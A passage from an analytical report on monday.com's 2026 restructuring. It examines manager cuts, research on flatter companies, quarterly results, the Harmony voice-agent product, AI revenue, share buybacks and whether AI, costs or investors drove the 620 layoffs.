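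Zinman also expected the engineers to help monday.com win bigger contracts and reach more senior buyers, so part of their cost is a sales cost. FinancialContent's *MNDY Q3 2026 deep dive* (2026) reports that management was expanding the team in November, while the job cuts were still disrupting sales and support.

Frontier's methods come from Customer Zero, an experiment monday.com ran on itself. For one week, employees stopped their regular jobs and competed to build AI agents. Zinman told SiliconANGLE that they built more than 3,600, of which about 2,000 were still running. With roughly 3,200 employees, a week of everyone's time equals about 60 years of work by one person. The number of agents still running does not show how much work they save. But more than 40% of those built had stopped running, which supports Zinman's argument that building an agent is easier than finding a lasting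 use for it.

### How many managers could have lost their jobs?

monday.com has not disclosed how many managers left, how many layers it had before the cuts or how many remain. Mann said only that the company had cut jobs in almost all departments, according to CTech. On the August call, Billy Fitzsimmons of Piper Sandler asked which types of roles the cuts had affected most. George answered for the sales organisation, which he said the company had "flattened", but gave no numbers.

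A simple calculation shows how many managers a company of this size might have. Everyone except the chief executive has one boss. In a company of N people, that makes N − 1 employees who report to someone. If every manager has s direct reports, then:

number of managers = (N − 1) ÷ s

monday.com had 3,169 employees at the end of June 2026. Without the 620, it would have 2,549. Those are real figures, but the numbers of direct reports in this table are only illustrations.

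| Reports per manager, before → after | Managers before | Managers after | Reduction | Reduction as a share of 620 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 8 | 528 | 319 | 209 | 34% |
| 6 → 10 | 528 | 255 | 273 | 44% |
| 5 → 10 | 634 | 255 | 379 | 61% |
| 4 → 10 | 792 | 255 | 537 | 87% |

Going from six direct reports per manager to ten accounts for fewer than half of the 620 job cuts. Some of those manager jobs would have become unnecessary anyway, because a smaller company needs fewer managers. With 2,549 people and still six reports per manager, monday.com would have about 425 managers, 103 fewer than before. Only the other 170 manager jobs, about 27% of the 620 cuts, would go because each remaining manager had a bigger team.

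The same change would remove just one layer. A company of 3,169 people with six reports per manager needs six levels, counting the chief executive and the staff at the bottom, while a company of 2,549 with ten reports per manager needs five.

Managers could make up most of the 620 only if monday.com had started with very small teams, of about four or five people per manager. That is possible in a company that had hired quickly and promoted many team leaders. But a company can also abolish a management post and keep the person as an ordinary team member, so fewer managers may have been dismissed than the table suggests. George's account of the sales cuts also suggests that many of those dismissed were not managers. Removing layers was probably part of the restructuring, but most of the people who lost their jobs were probably not managers.

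### What research finds about flatter companies

Companies were removing layers of management long before AI agents existed. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) studied the reporting lines and pay of managers at large American companies. It used confidential data that the consulting firm Hewitt Associates collected from 300 companies between 1986 and 1999, according to *The Flattening Corporation* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

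Over that period, more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from the division heads, the lowest managers responsible for a unit's profit. Division heads who moved closer to the top received higher pay and larger long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf took this as evidence that companies had changed more than their organisation charts, and they interpreted the overall pattern as a delegation of authority.

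However, a 2012 article in The European Business Review on Wulf's later research concludes that having more executives report to the chief executive moves decisions up, not down. Many of the new executives run one function, such as marketing or finance, for the whole company. A division head then has fewer bosses above her, but she may need a chief marketing officer's agreement on advertising she used to plan herself.

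The article links this centralisation to companies that narrowed their focus and invested heavily in information technology. monday.com was making similar changes, and Zinman described the restructuring to analysts as "fewer things, more focus". But the company was also giving the CRM and service products their own developers and sales plans, which should move decisions down. If the head of monday service can now change a price or hire a developer without asking Mann or Zinman, that would suggest decisions have moved down.

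Competition is one reason companies flatten. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf found that stronger competition led American companies to remove positions between the chief executive and division managers. They used the opening of trade as a natural experiment because it increased competition for reasons outside any one manager's control. Their finding fits monday.com's explanation that it had to move faster in a changing market, but it does not show that companies perform better after they flatten.

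Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, praised Wulf's work as careful but argued that the data do not show companies becoming smaller and flatter in general. New technology makes it cheaper both to coordinate people inside a company and to buy from outside, so it could make the hierarchy flatter or taller. The Hewitt data cover only the top of very large companies, so they provide little evidence about team leaders at a software company with 3,000 employees.

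Research by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim deals more directly with automation, using a theoretical model of when a company should make decisions at the top and when it should leave them to lower managers. According to Quality Digest, their work challenges the common belief that technology gives lower-level managers more authority. At monday.com, for example, an agent that summarises every team's board each morning could let a chief executive make decisions that once needed a manager's knowledge of the team. A theoretical model cannot show what happened at companies that cut managers and gave AI as the reason.

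### Speed, coaching and overloaded managers

Executives usually flatten a company to save money and speed up decisions. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, laid off thousands of employees, particularly middle managers, to become more like a young company. By 2025 the business press was calling the trend the "Great Flattening". McGraw Hill's *The Flattening Management Trend in Today's Workplace* (2025) lists a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Your Boss Doesn't Have Time to Talk to You".

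A manager who talks to each direct report for half an hour a week spends three hours on these conversations with six reports and five hours with ten. The two extra hours are manageable, but the manager also takes on more hiring, pay decisions and disputes.

The drug and chemicals company Bayer went much further. Under its chief executive, Bill Anderson, it increased managers' direct reports from 6 to 90 within two years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Bayer's Bill Anderson*. Half-hour conversations with 90 people would take 45 hours a week. Bayer's managers therefore cannot coach people in the usual way, and Anderson argues that feedback from colleagues works better than reviews by managers.

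Riviera Partners, an executive search firm, warns that when companies remove managers, the remaining leaders take on their work, stop coaching and prepare fewer people for promotion. It also warns that independent teams duplicate each other's work. This is the opinion of a firm that earns money by recruiting leaders, but duplication is a plausible risk for monday.com's separate CRM and service teams.

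Coaching may matter more at monday.com in 2026 because the company is asking many of its remaining employees to learn new jobs. Salespeople who used to sell seats now have to explain AI credits and agents, but George told analysts the sales team was already fairly fluent in AI and didn't need a big training event.

Roberto (2012) argued in a blog post about Wulf's research that a company that removes layers of management must also make clear who can now decide what. He added that informal hierarchies often matter more than the official one. This is a particular risk at monday.com because its two founders still run the company, and employees may keep seeking their approval regardless of the new organisation chart. monday.com has not published which decisions its teams can now make without the founders.

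## August to December 2026: results after the layoffs

monday.com published two sets of quarterly results after announcing the layoffs, on 10 August and 9 November 2026. Both times it beat analysts' forecasts for revenue, and both times its shares fell. The August results cover April to June, so they describe the company before the cuts. The November results are the first to include them.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
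|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $364.6 million | $377.5 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 22% | 19% |
| Analysts' average revenue forecast | about $355 million | $369.2 million |
| Non-GAAP operating profit | $61.1 million | $89.4 million |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | 16.8% | 23.7% |
| The same margin a year earlier | 15% | 15% |
| GAAP operating margin | −0.4% | 8.3% |
| Net dollar retention (NDR) | 109% | 108% |
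| Revenue guidance for the next quarter | $368–370 million | $380–382 million |
| Growth at that guidance | 16–17% | about 14% |

The second-quarter figures come from LSEG and CTech. Most third-quarter figures come from FinancialContent's *monday.com’s (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops* (2026), and the year-earlier revenue figure comes from *monday.com Announces Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025).

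### Second-quarter results, 10 August

The profit margin was rising before the layoffs. In the second quarter, monday.com spent 41% of its revenue on sales and marketing, down from 47% a year earlier, because revenue grew by 22% while this spending grew by about 6%. Research and development spending rose from 20% of revenue to 23%.

Existing customers were staying but increasing their spending by less. Glazer told analysts that gross retention, the share of existing revenue that a company keeps before counting extra purchases, was at a historic high. NDR, which includes those purchases, slipped from 110% to 109%, and Glazer now expected 108% for the year. He said that fewer customers than expected had upgraded to a more expensive plan or bought a second product, although the number of seats at large customers was still growing by more than 10% a year.

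Taylor McGinnis of UBS noticed that CRM, service and dev had added less annual recurring revenue (ARR) than in earlier quarters. She asked whether customers who were busy adopting AI were less interested in buying seats and other products. Zinman pointed instead to weak demand from small businesses and to the company's own changes, and said he expected growth in the three products to speed up again.

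Brent Thill of Jefferies raised another warning sign. Deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid that the company has not yet counted as revenue, had fallen from the previous quarter, which had not happened in the previous nine quarters. Glazer replied that he preferred to judge the business by its remaining performance obligations, which also include contracts that customers have not yet paid for. The fall in deferred revenue still means that new payments did not keep up with the revenue monday.com was recording.

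### Why monday.com did not raise its revenue forecast

Monday.com's shares fell about 10% before trading opened on 10 August, according to Calcalistech's *Monday’s AI business surges, but investors send shares down* (2026). They were down as much as 12% in early trading, then recovered to a loss of about 5%. The article attributes the fall mainly to the company's 2026 revenue forecast, which it left unchanged at $1,466 million to $1,474 million.

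The company kept its revenue forecast for the year unchanged, which in effect lowered its forecast for the second half. In May it had expected second-quarter revenue of about $354 million, which would have been growth of 18% or 19%. Actual revenue was roughly $10 million higher, so the same total for the year meant roughly $10 million less in the second half. Analysts had complained about the same thing in August 2025.

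Monday.com's guidance implied that growth would slow in the second half of the year, although CTech also wrote that the company expected it to accelerate. The company forecast growth of 16% to 17% in the third quarter, and its annual forecast left about $385 million in revenue for the fourth, which would be growth of 15%.

Glazer gave two main reasons for caution. First, the layoffs would have some short-term effect that nobody could measure yet, and he did not want to add an ambitious sales target to that risk. Second, the price increases of 2024 and 2025 were dropping out of year-over-year comparisons. Raimo Lenschow of Barclays objected that the company must have already known about the price increases, which leaves the layoffs as the new reason for caution.

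Lenschow then asked whether monday.com was changing how it sold or only expected general disruption. Glazer agreed that it was only disruption. This is hard to reconcile with the July letter to staff, in which Mann and Zinman announced a new way of selling, or with George's account, a moment later, of cuts among staff who served smaller customers. Having fewer salespeople for small customers would reduce sales even if the remaining staff worked as well as before.

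On 22 July, monday.com forecast a non-GAAP operating margin of about 15% for the year. Less than three weeks later, it raised the forecast to about 16%.

### The $21.4 million charge

monday.com recorded a restructuring charge of $21.4 million in the second quarter, which turned a GAAP operating profit of about $20 million into a loss of $1.5 million. Most of the charge was a write-down of office space in Israel, and of building work on it, that the company no longer needed. According to CTech, it no longer needed the space because it had abandoned its plans to keep expanding its workforce.

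The date of that decision is not public, but monday.com had very probably given up the space by 30 June, three weeks before it announced the layoffs, because a company records this kind of loss in the period when the asset loses its value. Since May, Glazer had been expecting headcount to stay flat, and a company that has stopped growing does not need 50% more office space, so the halt in hiring alone could explain the charge.

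In its July filing, monday.com had forecast net charges of $45 million to $55 million for the whole restructuring, as Kovar reported. If the $21.4 million counts towards that total, about $24 million to $34 million remained for later quarters, mostly for severance.

### Harmony, October 2026

On 19 October monday.com began selling Harmony, a platform for AI agents that make and answer sales calls. It sells Harmony to medium-sized and large companies as a separate brand, outside the AI Work Platform. Monday.com also held its Elevate conference that month. *Enterprise work management at Elevate* (Knight, 2026) identifies AI agents, app building and governance as the conference's main themes.

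When someone fills in an online form to ask about a car loan, a salesperson in many companies rings back hours later, by which time the customer may have gone elsewhere. A Harmony agent can ring at once, ask about income and the car, answer objections and decide whether the person is a serious customer. If so, it transfers the call to a salesperson with a summary of the conversation.

Harmony combines voice technology that monday.com acquired from OneAI with several small language models, each trained for one job, such as recording data or handling objections. It does not depend on general models from other companies, whereas most of monday.com's other agents run on Anthropic's Claude by default. monday.com says Harmony's agents reply in about 200 milliseconds, roughly the pause people leave between turns in a conversation. Small models are usually faster and cheaper to run than large ones.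 The lower cost could help the gross margin, which Glazer expected to fall because of computing costs.

Public evidence of how well Harmony works is limited. *monday.com's Harmony voice AI lifted car broker's deals 9%, client says* (Rijo, 2026) reports only one customer result, from a British car finance broker that closed 9% more deals in less than a year. But monday.com did not explain how the broker measured the increase, and a rise in demand for car loans could have the same effect. A fair test would randomly assign enquiries to Harmony or to the broker's own staff.

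monday.com also advertised a contact rate of "up to 70%", meaning the share of potential customers the agents manage to reach. As a maximum, this gives no idea of what a typical customer should expect. Rijo noted as well that the company did not say whose conversations it had used to train the models or whether those people had consented.

Harmony could bring in revenue that does not depend on seats. It had been on sale for only three weeks when monday.com published its next results, so it cannot have contributed much to them.

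### Third-quarter results, 9 November

Revenue was $377.5 million, $8.5 million above the middle of monday.com's August guidance. Non-GAAP operating profit beat the company's forecast by more, reaching $89.4 million against a forecast of $57 million to $59 million.

Even if all the extra revenue had become profit, it would account for only about $8.5 million of the $31 million difference. The other $23 million came from lower costs than the company had planned. The company spent about $288 million in the quarter on a non-GAAP basis, $15 million less than in the previous quarter.

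In August Glazer had said the layoffs would save $100 million a year, or about $161,000 for each of the 620 jobs. That is $25 million a quarter, but the company announced the cuts three weeks into the third quarter, and some employees would have stayed on the payroll during a notice period. Glazer had also said the company would reinvest "the vast majority" of the savings in staff, products and AI. A fall of $15 million is about what one would expect if most of the savings had taken effect and monday.com had not yet reinvested much of the money.

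Third-quarter GAAP operating profit, which counts share-based pay and restructuring charges, was about $31 million, $58 million less than the non-GAAP figure. In the second quarter, items other than the restructuring charge accounted for about $41 million of the difference between the two measures. If those items stayed at that level, net restructuring charges in the third quarter were roughly $17 million. They could well have been higher, since a company with a fifth fewer employees normally records less share-based pay.

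Non-GAAP profit rose by $28 million from the second quarter, but free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from 14.4% of revenue to 4.2%, or about $16 million. Severance is a likely cause. But adding back even $35 million, the most monday.com expected to pay in severance and related costs, would bring free cash flow to about $51 million, no more than in the second quarter.

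Billings, the amount a company charges its customers in a period, offer part of an explanation. They are usually calculated as revenue plus the change in deferred revenue. monday.com's billings were $374.8 million, slightly below its revenue, so deferred revenue seems to have fallen again.

#### Guidance for the fourth quarter

monday.com forecast revenue of $380 million to $382 million for the fourth quarter. According to EconoTimes' *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026’s Final Quarter* (2026), the company said this outlook reflected its spending on sales to large customers, product development and AI, as well as short-term difficulties in becoming an "AI-first" company.

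Analysts had expected $385.7 million, almost exactly what monday.com's August figures had implied. The company had beaten its third-quarter forecast by $8.5 million but lowered its fourth-quarter forecast by about $4 million. It had done much the same in November 2025, and its fourth-quarter forecast then proved about $5 million too low.

The new revenue forecast may also be too low. If monday.com beat it by $8.5 million again, revenue would reach about $389.5 million and growth would be just under 17%, still the slowest of any quarter since the slowdown began.

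### How much AI brings in

AI products had reached $36 million of ARR by the third quarter, according to FinancialContent's *Why monday.com (MNDY) stock is down today* (2026). monday.com had said in August that this figure doubled between the first and second quarters, but did not publish the amount. McGinnis estimated the second-quarter figure at around 1% of total ARR, or about $15 million, which suggests it roughly doubled again by the third quarter.

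FinancialContent put total ARR at $1.51 billion, which would make AI about 2.4% of it. That figure may be an estimate and not the company's own, because it is exactly four times the quarter's revenue. Mann had said that ARR passed $1.5 billion in July, so the true total was probably a little higher by the end of September, and the AI share a little lower.

AI now accounts for a much larger share of monday.com's ARR growth than of its total ARR. In the second quarter, AI made up 17% of net new ARR. Between the second and third quarters, monday.com's quarterly revenue rose by $12.9 million, or about $52 million annualized, while AI ARR rose by roughly $20 million. If total ARR rose by about as much as annualized revenue, AI supplied more than a third of the increase, and monday.com's other products added less ARR than they had in the second quarter.

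Zinman told analysts in August that customers were "actively choosing" AI and "not simply inheriting" it. This is only partly true of new customers, who have had to buy AI credits with their seats since May, sometimes with a discount that cancels the cost. Depending on how monday.com counts these discounted sales, AI ARR could rise without customers paying more in total.

Mann gave better evidence when he said customers were using up their credits and voluntarily buying more. By November, more than 30% of customers paying over $50,000 a year were also paying for credits. There were 5,038 customers of that size, so at least 1,500 had signed up for a charge that existing customers could still avoid. The amounts were modest. Even if all $36 million came from these customers, they would be spending an average of less than $24,000 a year each on AI.

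### What slowed growth

In November, management blamed the slowdown on disruption after the layoffs, the company's shift away from small businesses, slower buying by large ones, and the new pricing. These causes overlap, and the published figures support some of them better than others.

The slowdown began before the layoffs. Growth had fallen by about a percentage point a quarter for a year, from 27% to 24%, and then dropped to 22% in the second quarter, which ended before the cuts. The weak dollar had added about a point to that 22%. Fewer upgrades, slower sales of other products and the fall in deferred revenue all date from the same quarter.

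Lost sales would also have done little damage to third-quarter revenue, because subscription revenue lags behind sales. Disruption should therefore show up mainly from the fourth quarter onwards, when guidance is weaker. FinancialContent reported that management saw the disruption mostly in salespeople's productivity and customer support, and expected it to continue.

monday.com said that giving small businesses a lower priority had led more of them to leave and fewer to join. This was a choice, although small customers had been hard to win since Google's search changes in 2025. Its effect on revenue is probably limited. At the end of 2025, customers with ten users or fewer brought in 19% of ARR. Total growth fell by about five percentage points between the first and third quarters of 2026. For these customers alone to cause that, growth in what they pay would have had to drop by about 28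 points in six months. Management's "small businesses" may include some firms with more than ten users, in which case the effect could be larger.

The evidence is clearest for slower purchases by large customers. The number of customers paying more than $50,000 a year rose by 553 in the first half of 2026, or about 277 a quarter, and by 204 in the third quarter. George had told analysts in August that he saw no material change in how long customers took to buy, so purchase times seem to have lengthened after the layoffs. But this could have several causes. For example, a customer might have lost its usual contact at monday.com, or its finance department might want to know what AI credits will cost before it signs.

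The new pricing may be slowing growth by delaying purchases. Management said large customers were more open than others to paying for both seats and credits, but that the new pricing made their purchases take longer and become more complicated. This is plausible, since a company can count its employees more easily than it can predict how much work an agent will do. Customer and revenue figures are not enough to distinguish this effect from ordinary delays. That would require comparing how long similar customers took to sign under the old and new pricing.

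Net dollar retention (NDR) is probably falling faster than the reported figures suggest. FinancialContent gave the third-quarter figure as 108% on 9 November and 112% a day later. The lower figure matches Glazer's forecast, and the higher one probably covers only customers with more than ten users. NDR is an average of four quarters, and it fell by one point in both the second and third quarters. Assuming equal weights, each one-point drop means that the newest quarter was about four points lower than the quarter it replaced. The rate for the newest quarter alone is probably below 108%.

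Mann and Zinman did not promise a quick recovery. Zinman told analysts that the change would not happen in a quarter, and Glazer said monday.com was probably "a few quarters" away from more stability. They plan to restore growth through AI products, Harmony and monday Frontier, the new team that helps large customers set up AI. One customer already had more than 87,000 seats.

### The share price after the layoffs

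monday.com's shares rose after the layoffs, fell after each set of results and were back near their starting point by 10 November. Prices marked "about" are calculated from percentages or market values.

| Date in 2026 | Price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | $73.02 | – |
| 21 July | about $73 | Last close before the layoffs |
| 10 August | about $83–89 | Second-quarter results |
| 23 October | about $104 | Harmony on sale for four days |
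| 29 October | $93.02 | – |
| 6 November | about $86 | Last close before the results |
| 9 November, morning | $82.14 | Third-quarter results |
| 10 November | about $76 | UBS lowers its price target |

The June price comes from FinancialContent's *monday.com Ltd* and the one for 29 October from a German article, *monday.com-Aktie* (2026).

The shares fell on the day of the layoffs, but by the eve of the August results they were at least a fifth higher than on 21 July. They briefly passed $100 in August, then lost this gain and regained it in October, when they rose 17.9% in one week. Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026) put the rise since the April low at 81%.

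Globes' headline gives monday.com too much of the credit. Its shares hit their low three months before the layoffs, and other software shares had also partly recovered, as the article says. One of the biggest daily gains in the October week, 6.5%, came as investors moved money from chipmakers into software companies. They had become less worried that AI agents would make ordinary software obsolete, according to CNBC reporting summarised by FinancialContent. Harmony may have helped, but the rise of almost $700 million in monday.com's market value that week is a lot to attribute to a new product with one published customer result.

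The shares were already falling again before the November results. They opened lower on 9 November and kept dropping. The next day UBS cut its price target from $95 to $90 and kept its neutral rating. Bannon (2026), in *monday.com (NASDAQ:MNDY) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from UBS Group*, reported that the new target was 17.83% above the current price, which implies a share price of about $76. At that price the shares were 11% below their level before the results and at only a little over half their price at the start of the year, but still about 5% higher than on the day before the layoffs.

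monday.com could no longer support the price as it had in the spring. It spent $182 million on its own shares in the second quarter, which used up the last of the $870 million its board had approved for buybacks. Its cash and securities had fallen to $1.07 billion.

Mann and Zinman, who were still running the company in November, now have more money tied to the share price. In the week before the August results, shareholders approved the disputed increase in their pay, from about $7 million to as much as $14 million each. Most of the increase is in shares. Their basic salaries will rise by 19% in 2027, to 110,000 shekels a month.

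## Were the layoffs caused by AI, by costs or by investors?

When Zinman announced the layoffs, he denied that monday.com wanted to cut costs, raise its margins or replace people with AI. He called the company's own use of AI "an accelerator of our growth", according to Kovar, and wrote that the cuts would adapt the company to its new vision. Critics doubted different parts of this account.

The debate mixes up four claims. Each predicts something different about what happened to the work and where the money went.

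| Claim | Who makes it | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does the work of the people who left | Some press reports, while Zinman denies it | The work continues with fewer people and little disruption |
| The new product needs different staff | Mann and Zinman | monday.com hires for other roles and spends most of the savings |
| Costs had to fall | Critics such as Ynet | Money was short or margins were falling, and the savings become profit |
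| Investors demanded higher profits | Ynet | Profit forecasts rise with the cuts, and the company takes other steps to please shareholders |

More than one of these explanations can be true, because a company can cut different jobs for different reasons. For example, a company that stops growing needs fewer recruiters, whether or not it sells AI agents.

### Had AI taken over the work?

*Monday.com звільняє сотні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site, says in its headline that AI is already working in place of the dismissed employees. The text of the article describes a company moving money into AI projects, but gives no example of a job that AI had taken over.

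Mann's figures support the claim better. In May he said that AI had raised output per developer by 32% since 2025. If that is right, monday.com could produce the same amount of software with 24% fewer developers (1 ÷ 1.32 is about 0.76), a deeper cut than it made. But the company was rebuilding its main product and wanted to produce more software. Its research and development costs were still rising in the second quarter.

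George's account of the sales cuts suggests a cause other than AI. He told analysts that outside partners could take on more of the smaller customers, so people at other companies would do part of the work. Some of the remaining work may stop. If the company had too many meetings, as it told its staff, it could hold fewer and need less work to arrange them.

Management reported lower sales productivity and disruption in customer support after the layoffs, according to FinancialContent. This suggests that AI was not already doing the work of the people who left, since customers and the remaining staff should then have noticed little change. The evidence is not conclusive, because any large reorganisation causes confusion for a while, even when the work itself has become easier.

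Revenue kept rising after a fifth of the staff had gone, but that says almost nothing about AI, because subscription revenue lags behind sales.

AI probably had a clearer effect on hiring than on the layoffs. Glazer had credited productivity gains from AI when monday.com dropped its plan to add roughly 470 people in 2026, though slower growth was also a good reason to hire less and may explain part of the decision. Zinman could be right that AI replaced none of the 620 people, and AI could still have left the company with fewer employees than it would otherwise have had.

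Zinman also had reasons to play down the idea that AI was replacing workers. His remaining employees would not want to hear that software could do their jobs. monday.com also still earns most of its money by charging per seat, and a customer that made the same 20% cut to its staff might need 20% fewer seats.

### Did the new product need different staff?

monday.com did begin to change its mix of staff. As CTech described it, the company was cutting layers and roles it considered less critical while recruiting specialists for its AI strategy. The clearest example is the team of deployment engineers that became monday Frontier. An engineer who builds AI agents at a customer's office needs skills that an account manager for small businesses may not have.

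The forecast for total headcount fits this explanation less well. Glazer told analysts in August to expect about 20% fewer employees at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, according to LSEG. That would be about 2,524 people, close to the 2,549 left after subtracting the 620 job cuts from June's headcount. So monday.com planned to hire only about as many people as would leave during the rest of the year.

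Monday.com could still replace employees who resigned with people who had different skills. If 10% of employees resign each year (an assumption, not a company figure), about 100 would leave between August and December. Even if the company replaced all of them with AI specialists, it would gain one specialist for every six jobs it cut.

George also told analysts that the sales team was already fairly fluent in AI, which suggests that selling the new product did not require a largely new sales force. But he was talking about the people who had stayed, so his remark does not show that those who left could have done the new work.

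The new product therefore helps explain which jobs monday.com cut and which it created, but it explains less well why the company became so much smaller.

### The promise to reinvest the savings

Mann and Zinman promised to reinvest "the vast majority" of the savings, which Glazer put at $100 million a year. Yet the increase in the margin forecast on 22 July added about $29 million to expected profit for 2026.

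The share of the $100 million that the company could save in 2026 depends on when it stopped paying the people who left. The table is based on Glazer's figure and the assumption that savings build up evenly over the year.

| Average date when pay stops | Savings in 2026 | Share needed to supply $29 million |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | $45 million | about two-thirds |
| 1 September | $33 million | almost nine-tenths |
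| 1 October | $25 million | more than all of it |

If the whole rise in the forecast came from the layoffs, monday.com planned to keep most of the first year's savings as profit. That would contradict its promise to reinvest, unless it meant to start in 2027.

However, the profit may not have come from the layoffs. When monday.com raised its forecast, the second quarter had been over for three weeks, and management must have had a good idea of the result. In the first half of the year, the company made $110 million of non-GAAP operating profit on $716 million of revenue, a margin of 15.4%. It needed only 14.6% in the second half to reach 15% for the full year, so the July forecast did not require any savings from the layoffs.

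The August forecast also fits the promise. *monday.com announces second quarter 2026 results* (2026) gives a range of $230 million to $234 million for the year's non-GAAP operating profit. That implies about $122 million for the second half, only $6 million more than the company would have made at its first-half margin. If it expected to save $33 million, it could spend about $27 million of that, or four-fifths, on other things and still meet the forecast.

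That calculation depends on what would have happened without the layoffs. If other costs were going to rise in the second half anyway, the savings had to cover the increase, which left less for new investment.

#### What happened in the third quarter

The third-quarter results fit the promise less well, since costs fell by $15 million from the second quarter and the margin reached 23.7%.

Even if monday.com had stopped paying all 620 people on 22 July, it would have saved only about $19 million by the end of September. Its costs fell by about $15 million, or four-fifths of that amount, so it had reinvested no more than a fifth of the savings unless other spending also fell. Because of notice periods, the layoffs probably saved less than $15 million, which would mean that other spending did fall.

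There is also an innocent explanation for this. A company can stop paying someone within weeks, but it may need months to hire an experienced engineer. In November monday.com was still expanding the Frontier team, and it named investment priorities among the reasons for its fourth-quarter outlook, as EconoTimes reported. One quarter of high profit shows that the founders had not yet kept their promise, but not that they had broken it.

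#### Where the money could go

Spending on research and development, the obvious place to reinvest, had already risen sharply before the layoffs, from $57.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to the financial data site Alpha Spread, to $83 million in the second quarter of 2026. When Scott Berg of Needham asked how long such high spending would last, Zinman said that research would remain a big investment but that he did not expect a significant further increase.

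Sales and marketing cost $149.4 million in the second quarter, by far the largest expense. George's and Zinman's forecasts for the sales force allow for some new spending but do not suggest a large expansion.

Much of the money saved could go to the companies that supply AI models. Glazer told analysts that there was "a lot of cost related to AI" and that this would reduce the savings. He expected computing costs to lower gross margin, and that drop alone could amount to about $59 million a year, more than half of the $100 million.

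monday.com could call such spending an investment in AI, and in a loose sense it would be. But when a customer's agent sorts a support request, the payment to Anthropic or OpenAI is a running cost, much like electricity. The company could spend most of the savings this way without hiring anyone or building anything new. Employees who read the July letter may have expected something different.

The 2027 results will allow a better test of the promise. If "the vast majority" means at least 80%, no more than $20 million of the annual savings should become profit. With 14% revenue growth, that would add a little over one percentage point to the 15.4% margin of early 2026, bringing it to about 17% in 2027. Glazer expects the margin to grow that year, so a slightly higher figure would not be surprising. A margin that stayed near 24% would be hard to reconcile with the promise, unless the company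 had found large savings elsewhere.

### Was monday.com short of money?

monday.com did not need the layoffs to pay its bills. At the end of June 2026 it held $853 million in cash and cash equivalents and $219 million in marketable securities. It also expected adjusted free cash flow of $280 million to $290 million for the year. This measure is the cash left after running costs and investment, except that it leaves out the cost of building the new headquarters.

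Monday.com's cash had fallen because it was buying its own shares. Simply Wall St's *monday.com (MNDY) Is Down 6.0% After AI Pivot, Job Cuts And Buybacks* (2026) gives the total as 10,485,913 shares for $870.03 million, or about $83 each. Most of the figures in the table are calculated from the company's spending and average prices.

| Period | Amount spent | Shares bought | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
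| 2025 | about $135 million | about 0.9 million | about $150 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $553 million | about 7.3 million | about $76 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $182 million | about 2.3 million | about $78 |
| Total | $870 million | 10.5 million | about $83 |

The buybacks cost 16 to 19 times the expected $45–55 million restructuring charge and almost nine times what the layoffs would save in a year. If monday.com had not spent $735 million on its own shares in the first half of 2026, its cash and securities would have grown by roughly $145 million. At the 10 November price of about $76, all the shares it had bought back were worth about $797 million, 8% less than it had paid.

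This comparison has limits because a company can spend its cash on shares only once but has to pay salaries every year. A healthy bank balance also does not prove that every job was worth its cost. But it gave monday.com time to consider other options, such as waiting for people to resign or retraining more of them.

After the layoffs, free cash flow was about $16 million in the third quarter of 2026, down from $92.3 million a year earlier. That is a reason to watch the next few quarters, but the company was still bringing in more cash than it spent.

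#### The case for lower costs

Monday.com's costs could have become a problem even though the company was not in danger. In the second quarter, its non-GAAP costs were about 20% higher than a year earlier and its revenue was 22% higher, so its margin was rising. But it now expects revenue growth of only about 14% in the fourth quarter. If costs had kept growing by 20% a year while revenue grew by 14%, its margin would have fallen from 16.8% in the second quarter to below 13% within a year.

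The company had already stopped expanding its staff before the layoffs, and headcount fell by 42 in the second quarter. That alone would probably have kept cost growth well below 20%, although the strong shekel and AI computing would still have pushed costs up.

The low share price also raised the cost of paying employees in shares, because monday.com had to issue more of them to provide the same value. An award worth $40,000 would have taken 170 shares at the end of 2024, when the price was $235, and almost 550 in July 2026, when it was $73. The company recorded $177 million of share-based pay in 2025. Granting that much every year at $73 would mean issuing about 2.4 million new shares annually, or more than 5% of the company. With a fifth fewer employees, it can issue fewer shares or give more to those who remain.

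Zinman's denial of cost-cutting is believable if he meant that monday.com was not in financial trouble, but much less so if he meant that costs played no part. The company had planned its staff and offices for faster growth than it was getting, which is also why it wrote down office space.

### Did investors demand the cuts?

In the months around the layoffs, the company took several steps that shareholders usually like. It finished its buybacks in the second quarter, cancelled its reserve of shares for staff in mid-July and raised its profit forecast on the day it announced the cuts.

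This order of events fits the idea that management was trying to support the share price and had used up one way of doing so. The evidence is only circumstantial, because a company that decided to shrink for other reasons would also have had to update its forecast and would have needed fewer shares for its staff.

Investors' reactions suggest that they cared at least as much about growth as about profit. The shares fell on the day of the layoffs even though the company had raised its profit forecast. They fell again in November, when non-GAAP operating profit was 53% above analysts' forecasts but revenue guidance was slightly below them.

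Analysts had similar priorities on the August call, the first after the layoffs. Ryan MacWilliams of Wells Fargo, Berg, Howard Ma of Guggenheim Securities and Raimo Lenschow of Barclays all asked about the cautious revenue forecast. Derrick Wood of TD Cowen asked where the company would reinvest the savings and what would happen to margins in 2027. But management had already raised the margin forecast twice by then, which may be why analysts had stopped asking for higher profits.

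Investors can also influence a company without making specific demands. By July, monday.com's shares had lost about half their value since the start of the year, and Wix and Atlassian had already made large layoffs. The Next Web described all three companies as part of a wider pattern in which growing software companies cut staff while investors worried about AI. The fall in the share price and the layoffs elsewhere probably had some influence on Mann and Zinman's decision, but the available evidence does not show how much.

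### The dispute over the founders' pay

About two weeks after the layoffs, shareholders approved doubling the maximum pay of founders Mann and Zinman, in a vote that Calcalistech called contentious. Each founder could reach the new maximum of $14 million in 2029.

CTech reported the cash terms:

| Part of the pay | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic salary in 2027 | 110,000 shekels a month, up 19% |
| Basic salary in 2028 | 115,000 shekels a month |
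| Basic salary in 2029 | 120,000 shekels a month |
| Target bonus | Up to 100% of annual salary |
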